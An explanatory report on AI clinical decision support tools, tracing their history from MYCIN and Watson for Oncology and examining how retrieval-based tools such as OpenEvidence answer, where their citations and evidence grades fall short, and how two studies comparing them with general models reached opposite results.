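# AI clinical decision support that draws on medical knowledge: benefits, limits and the doctor's responsibility

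## What clinical decision support is and how AI tools answer from the literature

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care but leaves the decision to the clinician. In the traditional form, described in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), a program matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised store of medical knowledge and shows the clinician the result. Typically, a doctor orders a drug on screen, and the system compares the order with usual doses and the patient's other drugs and warns the doctor if something clashes. Sutton and colleagues judge that such checks have generally reduced prescribing errors. They also describe alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many trivial warnings start to dismiss important ones.

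The newest decision support tools use large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that write answers to questions in ordinary language. Doctors now ask such software millions of questions a month. Some use a specialised tool, which is an LLM product built for clinicians on medical sources, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Others use a general model, which is an LLM built for all purposes, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In both cases the doctor makes the decision, and in a negligence case a court judges it against the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances.

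### The knowledge behind the advice

Evidence about treatments starts with single studies. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, are the most trusted. A systematic review uses a stated method to gather every study on a question, and often pools the results. Guideline panels turn reviews into recommendations. Drug references and official labels give doses, interactions and reasons not to prescribe. *How are ontologies implemented to represent clinical practice guidelines*, a protocol for a systematic review, starts from a "pyramid" of evidence with decision support at the top. It also cites a meta-analysis in which decision support had only a small effect on how closely clinicians followed guidelines, so good sources do not guarantee better care.

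Panels usually use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, where treatment isn't assigned at random, starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or indirectness (differences between the people studied and the patients in question). They can raise it, for instance when the effect is very large. They rate each outcome separately, and the panel then makes a separate decision about how strongly to recommend the treatment.

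A doctor might want to prescribe apixaban, an anticlotting drug, to a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. Her kidneys, which clear part of the drug, work poorly. Her serum creatinine is 2.0 mg/dl, which for a woman of her age and weight (64 kg) means a creatinine clearance of about 23 ml a minute by the usual formula. The ARISTOTLE trial, which compared apixaban with the older drug warfarin in some 18,000 patients, excluded people with a clearance below 25 ml a minute. Its evidence is therefore indirect for her, although it is strong for most patients with atrial fibrillation.

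The official labels also give different doses for her. The US label halves the standard dose of 5 mg twice a day when a patient meets at least two of three conditions (age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 or more). She meets one, so she gets the full dose. The European label halves the dose for anyone with a clearance of 15 to 29, so in Europe she gets 2.5 mg twice a day. A good answer to her doctor's question would have to include most of this.

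### From MYCIN to Watson for Oncology

The first programs to give such advice stored their knowledge as rules. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s, used some 600 IF-THEN rules to choose antibiotics for severe infections. One rule was roughly that if the bacterium came from the blood, is rod-shaped and Gram-negative (a staining result), and the patient has serious burns, there is weak evidence (0.4, where 1 is the maximum) for *Pseudomonas*. The program worked backwards from the goal of naming the organism and prompted the doctor for the facts its rules required. The doctor could ask why it needed a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules.

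MYCIN's advice was good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) wrote up ten difficult meningitis cases as vignettes, which are written patient cases used to test clinical reasoning. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions of MYCIN, of eight Stanford physicians and students, and of the doctors who had treated the patients, without knowing that one set came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists in the Stanford group. The study covered only ten cases and the raters often disagreed with each other, but the result doesn't suggest that poor accuracy held the program back.

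Still, no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by MYCIN's developers, explains why. A consultation could take half an hour to an hour, and the doctor would spend much of that time typing in laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. Most physicians were also content with how they already chose antibiotics. MYCIN's knowledge became outdated too, because active work stopped in 1978 and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had changed practice for many common infections.

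Edited references rely on people to keep them current. UpToDate, which the kidney specialist Burton Rose started in 1992, employs physicians to write and revise reviews of clinical topics, with graded recommendations. The doctor looks up the topic, reads the review and applies it to the patient. This process is slow, but anyone can easily check where a recommendation comes from by reading the paragraph around it and the references below.

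From about 2014, IBM sold Watson for Oncology as a system that processed medical studies, guidelines and doctors' notes and recommended cancer treatments, showing the preferred option in green, alternatives in orange and the rest in red. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports the findings of a 2017 investigation by the news site STAT. The recommendations came from a couple of dozen physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, who entered what they would do for each type of patient, sometimes with little evidence. Watson searched the literature only to display relevant papers beside each recommendation. It had not derived the recommendation from those papers, so a doctor could not check the reason for the advice by reading them.

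Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, give a somewhat more positive account of the system's sources, with US national guidelines as a main source alongside the hospital's expertise. On either account, people had to curate the knowledge by hand. The hospital's lead trainer told STAT that keeping the system up to date was a struggle, and mentioned a conference presentation that had changed lung cancer treatment worldwide within a week.

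Watson's advice also did not carry over well to other countries. Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors, with rates ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. At one Chinese lung cancer centre, the two agreed in 121 of 165 cases, according to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*. Of the 44 disagreements, 28 involved two drugs that Watson did not offer because Chinese regulators had approved them but American ones had not. Agreement is a weak test in any case, because it shows how closely the software matches what doctors already do, not who is right when they differ. IBM had run no clinical trial that could show whether patients did better.

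In July 2018, Fortune (2018) relayed a further STAT report on internal IBM documents that contained "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the documents, the cause was training on hypothetical patients. IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bad recommendations had arisen in system testing and had not gone to real patients (Advisory Board, 2018). There was no report of harm. A better, more ordinary explanation for the failure is probably that hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient for advice that, at one Florida hospital STAT visited, gave the oncologist no new information. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business.

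With LLMs, nobody has to enter recommendations one by one, which had been the bottleneck in both systems. By 2023, evaluations put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, near expert level on the US medical licensing examination, as Everett, Bunning and colleagues note in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). But an LLM on its own answers from patterns learned in training, so it can miss later changes to guidelines. It can also produce fluent falsehoods, and it gives the doctor no sources to check.

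### How a tool answers from the literature

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The software first finds relevant documents, and the LLM then writes its answer from them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a RAG system for dermatology, and describe in unusual detail how it works. On cases published after the models' training had ended, retrieval raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%, and that of Gemma 3, a much weaker model, from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the questions for which the search had found enough evidence. The same kind of system, given heart and kidney sources, would handle the apixaban question as follows.

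The doctor types the question, and the software turns it into a search plan. In CORA, an LLM chooses which collections to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones, here perhaps the dose in atrial fibrillation and the dose in severe kidney disease. The question itself can cause an error if the doctor leaves out the patient's weight, because no later step can then apply the US rule properly. The answer may still look just as complete.

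Before any search, the software splits its documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question the same way and retrieves the passages with the closest lists, 50 of them in CORA. The right paper can be missing from the library because the publisher never licensed it or because it came out last week. The search can also miss a paper that is in the library. For example, the most useful study might compare the two doses in "stage 4 chronic kidney disease", while the doctor typed a creatinine value.

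As a safeguard at this step, CORA uses an LLM to check whether the passages are sufficient, identify what is missing and search again, for up to three rounds. The LLM found the evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 examination-style questions. The library for that test consisted of 72 guidelines and one textbook, so we can infer little from the figure about commercial tools with far larger collections. But it suggests how often a tool without such a check would answer from insufficient evidence. A missed paper is the hardest error in the chain for the doctor to catch, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing and she would have to repeat the search herself to find it.

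A second program then compares each passage with the question more closely and ranks them. CORA passes the best ten to the LLM that writes the answer. Chanda and colleagues describe a ranking by relevance, not by certainty as GRADE defines it. An old review that repeats the words of the question can therefore push a current drug label out of the ten. If the US label is among the ten and the European one is not, a doctor in Munich gets the American dose with no hint that another rule exists, the same problem Watson had in China.

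The LLM then receives the question, the numbered passages and an instruction to use nothing else. It can misstate a passage, for example by changing "at least two of these conditions" to "any of these conditions", so that the woman gets half the dose that the US label prescribes. It can also fill a gap from its training. If the doctor also asked whether the patient's blood pressure drug affects apixaban, and none of the ten passages covers it, the model may still supply an answer, because the instruction is only text and can't prevent this. That answer may well be true, but it reads just like the sentences that rest on a source.

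Finally, the model cites its sources by listing the numbers of the passages it used, which the software turns into links. The model generates this list along with the rest of the answer, so the list can also be wrong. Typically, the cited page covers the right drug and disease but doesn't contain the claim. For example, an answer might cite a review of apixaban in kidney disease for a dose that the review never gives. Physicians who read CORA's citations judged that 60.6% of the cited sources supported its answer, and they were more likely to abandon their own correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A doctor who has access to the source and opens it can easily spot a bad citation.

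### Errors in the advice and errors in its use

An AI tool can give wrong advice in two ways. An error of omission is a failure to recommend something the patient needs, such as a drug to prevent clots for a man with atrial fibrillation and a previous stroke. An error of commission is a recommendation of something the patient should not have, such as ibuprofen for a woman in pain whose kidneys are failing. A doctor may notice the ibuprofen when she reads the tool's advice, but she has to think of the missing drug herself.

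Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, as when a doctor who used to look up every dose in severe kidney disease now signs whatever the tool displays. This does no harm while the tool is right. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong. For example, the tool misstates the US rule, and the doctor prescribes the halved dose. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. One cause is alert fatigue, as when a doctor dismisses a warning that the antibiotic clarithromycin is dangerous together with the patient's simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, because the last twenty warnings were trivial.

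Reducing one of these two failures tends to increase the other. A doctor who distrusts all of a tool's advice avoids overreliance but loses whatever the tool had to offer. She needs a way to tell good advice from bad in the case at hand. Physicians whom the Stanford group surveyed in 1980 seem to have recognized this. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they ranked a program's ability to explain its reasoning above every other requirement. MYCIN could meet that requirement because a doctor can read a rule and disagree with it. Newer tools search a much larger body of text. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, adds more than a million records a year. A tool that searches this literature can offer only a summary and some links, and following every link would use up the time the tool was meant to save. This leaves open whether a doctor can benefit from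 advice based on more literature than anyone can read and still be able to judge it.

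## OpenEvidence: what doctors ask and what the answers rest on

OpenEvidence is the AI tool that American doctors use most to search the medical literature. Daniel Nadler founded the company in the early 2020s, and in September 2026 investors valued it at $15 billion. Users sent it more than 42 million questions that month, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026). The company also says that 65% of US physicians use it, but that figure is not an independent measurement.

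### The product and who pays for it

Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) reviewed the product for health librarians in *OpenEvidence*. Verified health professionals and students in the United States and Canada get free, unlimited access, while other people get a restricted version with a weekly cap on questions. In 2026 the company withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom, citing the EU's AI Act, according to *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper Avvenire. The company and Anthropic are also rolling out a free version in about 100 low- and middle-income countries, according to Mint's *What is OpenEvidence, the ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ valued at $15 billion*.

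Doctors type a question in ordinary language and can include the patient's age, other illnesses and current drugs. After a short wait they get a summary of the research, linked references and suggested follow-up questions. A slower mode, Deep Consult, writes a longer report. Mint relays everyday examples that doctors gave NBC News. One had asked whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medication, and another had confirmed that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan and not an X-ray. One doctor told The New York Times that he had started with factual questions and now treats the app as "a consultant, a thought partner".

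By April 2026 the company had licences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the publisher Wiley, Cochrane (which produces systematic reviews) and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (which writes US cancer guidelines). For journals outside these agreements, the tool may have only an abstract, and doctors can't easily tell which journals those are.

Answers to the same question can also change over time. Martyniuk and McNeil asked Deep Consult the same question about cervical screening on 15 April and 13 May 2026, and got 13 references the first time and 23 the second. UpToDate, which costs $579 a year, had an article on the topic with 74 references, a date of last revision, and a list of authors with their financial disclosures. Two doctors who ask OpenEvidence the same question may therefore get different advice, and neither can look up who wrote it.

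OpenEvidence is free because drug companies pay to advertise on it. In MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026), Nadler explains that the software shows an ad during the few seconds it needs to find evidence, then removes it once the answer is ready. The company records which topics a clinician engages with and can use this to match ads to her specialty and interests. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, citing the Financial Times, puts expected advertising revenue for 2026 at $400 million to $500 million.

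In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises an "impenetrable separation" between answers and ads, which it says run on unconnected systems. Doctors cannot verify this. Even if the ads don't affect the answers, they could still influence the doctors who read them. A cardiologist who asks about anticlotting drugs may see an ad for one of them just before she reads the advice. Michael Robinson of Craft Ventures, an investor in the company, told MedCity News that drugmakers benefit from reaching doctors at the moment of a search. Nadler has said the company is developing a version without ads for large hospital systems.

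The company advertises the tool as a help with "high-stakes clinical decisions". However, its legal notice, as quoted in Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), says the service is not meant as a platform for diagnosis or a substitute for professional judgement.

### What doctors ask

The first large study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence, by Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, on 15 October 2026. It covered 271 million queries sent between January 2024 and June 2026 by 952,008 clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and that the average user went from 18 questions a month to 39.5. By 2026, about 90% of those who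 used it in one month came back the next.

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The company supplied de-identified data but did not fund the study, which had federal funding. The conflict of interest matters less for a count of queries than for a judgement of quality, but the counts do not fully match the company's own. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* gives more than 690,000 verified US physicians as of July 2026, well above the number in the study. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of a user.

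The researchers used an LLM to sort the queries by purpose. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% concerned a clinical decision. Among physicians, treatment and management made up 33.1% of queries and diagnosis 13.9%. Psychiatrists were the specialists most likely to ask about medications, while cancer and blood specialists, the heaviest users, were the most likely to ask about particular studies. So doctors use the tool partly to look up information and partly to get advice about patients they are treating.

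Younger doctors use OpenEvidence most. Physicians within ten years of graduating from medical school sent 61.8% of physicians' queries, and residents and fellows, who are still in specialist training, sent 27.2%. Physicians with at least 20 years of experience sent 16.5%. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked more questions per person than physicians did.

Many of the questions fall outside the doctor's own field. About 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries were about topics other than anaesthesia. These percentages probably overstate how often doctors ask about unfamiliar topics, because surgeons deal with infections, diabetes and blood thinners every week. Still, Jena named these out-of-field questions as one of the study's two main findings, and they affect whether doctors can check what they read.

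Suppose a surgeon has a patient with Parkinson's disease who is vomiting after a hip operation. Metoclopramide, a common drug for nausea, blocks dopamine and can make Parkinson's worse. A neurologist already knows this and gains nothing from the tool, but the surgeon may not know it, and an answer that steers him to ondansetron instead could spare the patient real harm. But suppose the patient also injects apomorphine for his Parkinson's, and the answer leaves out that combining it with ondansetron can cause a severe drop in blood pressure. The neurologist would probably notice the omission, but a surgeon unfamiliar with the interaction has no reason to look for it.

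Doctors' checking habits make this worse. Most doctors NBC News interviewed said they open the linked sources only when a result is unexpected, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. That is a sensible way to save time in their own field, where a wrong answer usually looks wrong. Outside it, the surgeon knows less about what to expect and is less likely to notice an error. The same goes for a resident in her first months, even in her own specialty. Some doctors are more careful, and one emergency physician told NBC News about usually clicking through to the papers.

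Jena said researchers still have limited information on how many doctors use AI, what they use it for, and how it affects patients. The *JAMA* data address the first two questions but not the effect on patients.

### Real citations and what they support

A doctor who checks an answer first needs the cited sources to exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the tool 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found three abstracts with attribution errors. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

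This is an advantage over some general models. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, graders asked OpenAI's model about 70 orthopaedic recommendations and found that 195 of its 2,736 references, or 7.13%, were fabricated. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* is a smaller comparison about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations, while 13 of the 39 from the Chinese model DeepSeek were invented. OpenEvidence probably does better because it links to documents it has already retrieved.

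Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the references support the claims attached to them. Ensuring that they do is the harder problem for RAG tools. In CORA, the dermatology system, physicians judged that only about three in five cited sources supported the answer. That figure can't be applied to OpenEvidence, which has a much larger library and different software, but Lotan and colleagues' audit gives no reason to assume that OpenEvidence's rate is close to 100%.

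The number of references is another obstacle. Answers in the audit averaged 33 citations each. A doctor who spent one minute on each citation would need over half an hour, about as long as a MYCIN consultation took in the 1970s. In practice she can open two or three, and the best choice is usually the one that supports the sentence she is about to act on.

The papers that the answers link to also sometimes misquote their sources. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* pools studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources they cite. The error rate was 12.7% in the studies where the reviewers had to estimate how many quotations had been checked, and 21.5% in the others. If a review article misreports a trial and the tool summarises the review faithfully, the answer is wrong even though its citation is correct. To catch the error, the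 doctor would have to find the trial in the review's reference list and read it too.

Studies of the tool's answers are few and small. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of literature up to January 2026, found 11 peer-reviewed evaluations. The tool did best on structured questions that a guideline answers, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. The reviewers also found errors of interpretation despite accurate citations, a type of error that the citation audit could not detect. Because the company updates the product continuously, a result from 2024 may be a poor guide to the version a doctor uses today.

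The review also found that OpenEvidence often reinforced clinical decisions instead of changing them. In one of the early studies, researchers at the Mayo Clinic, which is an investor in the company according to Avvenire, tried it on five patient cases. They judged its recommendations correct and evidence-based but saw less effect on treatment decisions, Realtid reports. There are at least two possible explanations, and five cases are too few to distinguish between them. The doctors may already have been right, so the tool did little more than reassure them. Or doctors may phrase questions around the plan they have in mind and get back evidence for it, which would be a problem because a doctor with a bad plan would feel more confident in it.

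Larger tests have since compared the tool with general models, with conflicting results. Trials with doctors as participants are also under way. In one, listed in a registry copy on the site Syfrah (2025), researchers score how appropriate residents' decisions are when the residents rely on OpenEvidence's output.

### What a summary inherits from the literature

Even a perfect summary is only as reliable as the studies it summarises. One problem is publication bias, the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often than others. Suppose researchers run ten equally large trials of a drug. In five, the drug reduces heart attacks by 25%, and in the other five it makes no difference, so the average reduction is 12.5%. If journals publish only the first five, every published paper will report 25%, and so will the summary. The doctor can't find the mistake by checking the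 citations, because they all support the answer. Reviewers who specialise in this search trial registries for unpublished studies, but a doctor is unlikely to have time to do that between appointments.

Trials often leave out pregnant women, very old people and people with several diseases, so there is little evidence about them. A summary then applies findings from other patients to them, as happened with the apixaban patient whose kidneys were too weak for the main trial. A similar problem arises when the references are mostly American, as they were in the first two of Martyniuk and McNeil's cervical screening reports (12 of 13 and 19 of 23). Martyniuk and McNeil also note that the default answers often assume the doctor is American, so a Canadian doctor has to type in where she works.

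Naming a location in the query may not be enough to make OpenEvidence's answer fit it. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Uruguay and Oman, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and named their own institution and country in each query. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than those from elsewhere. The study was exploratory and its authors did the rating themselves, so the percentages are uncertain. Better results for US searches are what one would expect from a library made up largely of American sources.

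Guidelines go out of date and contradict each other. In 2018, for example, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a government-backed panel, recommended a cervical smear test every three years from the age of 21. In 2020 the American Cancer Society recommended starting at 25, with a test for the virus that causes most cervical cancers. A tool that retrieves both guidelines has to present the conflict. If it retrieves only one, a 22-year-old's doctor will get a clear answer with a good citation and no sign of the disagreement. Choosing the newer guideline doesn't settle the matter, because the two bodies disagree about how to weigh the benefits against the harms. Doctors who suspect a conflict can handle it fairly easily by asking the tool whether other guidelines differ.

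The best-measured problem is that AI tools cite retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn because of serious error or fraud. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 such papers, most of them medical. When asked for an overview of a paper's topic or for relevant articles, Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases and SciSpace, a tool built for researchers, did so in 8. The researchers also asked each tool to summarise the paper and say whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting everything right for 8 of the 15 papers, while the three research tools did not get everything right for any of them.

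The researchers analysed OpenEvidence separately because it covered only some of the papers. It did well in the overviews but poorly when they asked it directly about retractions. The overviews matter more to doctors because that is what they normally use the tool for. The sample is tiny, though, and some retractions matter more than others. One of the 15 papers was a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the journal withdrew in 2018 and republished with a corrected analysis and broadly similar findings.

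General models have the same weakness when they answer from memory. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. Each model wrongly classed between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. False alarms were very rare, at 28 among some 34,000 sound articles. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested models with one question for each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on a retracted paper, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek one. DeepSeek's low figure may not reflect caution about retractions. ChatGPT was the best at finding the paper behind each question, which made it more likely to base its answer on a retracted one.

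Retraction should be the easiest of these problems to fix. PubMed and Crossref, the publishers' shared database, carry retraction notices, and Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that developers check every reference against them before showing an answer. A doctor can do the same for a single paper in seconds. It is harder to trace the reviews and guidelines that relied on a withdrawn study before anyone knew it was unsound.

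### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026 OpenEvidence added a feature called EvidenceGrade, which gives the evidence behind an answer a letter grade. According to its press release (OpenEvidence, 2026), the company added the feature because AI systems that summarise several sources tend to obscure differences in their quality. A sentence based on a large randomised trial reads much like one based on a study of twelve patients.

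Nadler described the method to Fierce Healthcare. The software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, and a trained model weighs the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are, and how directly they apply to the question. Grade A means the evidence comes from the best study designs achievable for that question. Grade B means the designs are suitable but the studies have notable limitations, such as modest sample sizes or the use of outcomes like a blood test in place of what patients care about. Grade C covers narrative reviews, expert opinion and seriously flawed studies of better design. Grade D covers case reports and laboratory work, and U means the software could not assign a grade.

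The company says the feature builds on GRADE, but the two can give quite different impressions of the same evidence. The feature gives a single letter, while GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires a separate rating for each important outcome. For an anticlotting drug, the evidence might be strong on strokes prevented and weak on bleeding in people with kidney failure, and one letter can't show both. Observational evidence about a treatment, which starts at low under GRADE, can get a B, or "moderate". An answer can also get an A based on a strong recommendation in a current guideline, although panels sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence because the disease is deadly and nothing else works.

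Some errors also don't affect the letter grade. The software grades only the papers it has retrieved, so a missed paper or an unpublished trial won't lower the grade. Nadler's list of criteria leaves out publication bias, which is one of GRADE's criteria. The letter also grades the evidence, not the summary, so an answer could misstate an excellent trial and still display an A. A hurried doctor may well read the A as a grade for the answer.

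EvidenceGrade is still probably an improvement on a bare list of 33 references. A doctor who sees a D can tell that she should be careful, which she might not have realised from the prose alone. OpenEvidence calls the feature "a starting point", and the press release gave no figures on how often the letters match an expert panel's ratings, which would be the obvious test. The GRADE Working Group is building its own automated rater, GRADErater. *AI enabled GRADE how the GRADE Working Group will use automation* (2026) describes it as bound by current GRADE guidance, with transparency and human oversight among its principles.

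### From the average to the patient

Suppose the evidence deserves its A, the summary is accurate, and the answer is that a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25%. The doctor still doesn't know whether to prescribe it. The 25% is a relative reduction, and what the patient gains depends on the risk he started with:

absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction

The drug lowers one man's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years from 20% to 15%. That is five percentage points, so doctors have to treat 20 patients like him to prevent one heart attack. For a man with a 2% risk, the drug lowers it to 1.5%, and doctors have to treat 200 patients like him. This is why BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* recommends giving effects in absolute terms.

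The difference can reverse the decision once the drug has a side effect. If the drug causes a serious bleed in 1% of the people who take it over the same period, whatever their risk of a heart attack, the results among 200 treated patients would be as follows.

| Baseline risk | Risk with the drug | Heart attacks prevented per 200 | Serious bleeds caused per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 10 | 2 |
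| 4% | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 1 | 2 |

If a bleed is about as bad as a heart attack, the drug is clearly worth taking at 20%, and its benefit and harm are equal at 4%. At 2% it does more harm than good. The trial, the citation and the grade are the same in all three rows. No paper records how a particular patient weighs the two outcomes, and someone who fears a heart attack far more than a bleed might reasonably accept the drug at 3%.

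The calculation assumes that the drug cuts risk by the same proportion in everyone. That is often roughly true, but a trial may have included too few low-risk patients to show it. The calculation also needs the patient's baseline risk. OpenEvidence supports more than 50 clinical calculators, some of which could help estimate it if the doctor enters his age, blood pressure and any other inputs the formula requires. If she asks only whether the drug works, "reduces the risk by 25%" is a correct answer for both men.

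## Two comparisons of specialised and general AI tools with opposite results

In June 2026, two groups of researchers compared OpenEvidence with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and got opposite results. Doctors grading for NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, gave the general models higher marks. In a study that OpenEvidence helped to organise, doctors preferred OpenEvidence. Both results could be right, because the researchers used different questions and graded the answers differently.

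### The NYU Langone study

Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. Makers of specialised tools claim that RAG over good medical sources improves answers. Oermann told Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, that his group wanted to find out whether it does. The group chose two specialised tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, and three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

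The researchers used three tests. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, each with one correct answer. HealthBench, which OpenAI built, consists of conversations in which the system must reply to the last message from a patient or health professional. An LLM scores the reply against a checklist that physicians helped to write. The researchers took 500 items from each.

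For the third test they used 100 questions that NYU Langone doctors had typed into the hospital's own secure version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three physicians to each answer. They gave marks from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with ordinary search results, because doctors come across it all the time. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, reports these scores:

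| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA scores are weak evidence. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Gemini's lead of 39 questions is too large to be chance, but MedQA is public, so a model may have been trained on the questions and their answers. Such a model can answer a test question correctly and still get a similar patient's case wrong. HealthBench is also public, so its scores may have the same problem.

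The HealthBench grades may also be biased. The paper's first draft contained only the two public tests, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had graded all the HealthBench replies. According to the *Peer Review File* of Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), one reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the test, the grader and one of the leading models. The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude, and added the third test with human graders. But the three models that now voted on the grades were also the general models under test, and the researchers acknowledged that this could introduce bias. The reviewer then advised treating the physicians' grades as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement, which seems right.

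The physicians' grades are harder to dismiss because the 100 queries had never been public, so no model could have memorised them, and because all twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two specialised tools. The gap was moderate, at 0.28 to 0.45 points on a four-point scale.

Poor clarity accounts for some of OpenEvidence's deficit. It averaged 2.84 for clarity and, if the overall score is a plain average of the four marks, about 3.37 on the other three. The physicians' written comments on OpenEvidence and Google AI Overview also particularly often mentioned incomplete content and omissions that affect safety, although the safety marks did not differ significantly between systems.

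UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models declined 1% to 3%. How much this lowered its score depends on how the physicians marked refusals. If they had given every refusal the lowest mark, its other answers would have averaged about 3.68, higher than Gemini's score. They probably marked refusals less harshly, since a refusal is at least safe. Still, a doctor who gets a refusal knows she has to look elsewhere, so a tool that refuses when its sources are limited may be more useful to her than its average score suggests.

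### Real-POCQi

OpenEvidence contacted a second group of researchers, Feng, Patel and colleagues, three days after the NYU paper came out. Less than two weeks later, the group posted a preprint (a paper that has not been peer reviewed) titled *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). They call their question set Real-POCQi, for "Real-world Point-Of-Care Queries".

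None of the authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, although two of them, Vishal Patel and Anupam Jena, also worked on the *JAMA* study of its users. The company, however, supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. The researchers controlled the statistical analysis, which they fixed in advance. Jean Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which.

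US physicians had sent the questions to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. An LLM reworded each one slightly to protect privacy. OpenEvidence then emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. They graded questions in their own specialties, making a total of 1,156 comparisons on 620 questions.

For each question, a physician saw answers from two of four systems: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The general models could search the web. The two answers appeared side by side in the same layout, without the systems' names. The physician chose the better answer on each of five qualities or called the two about equal. Two thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the others also saw the citations.

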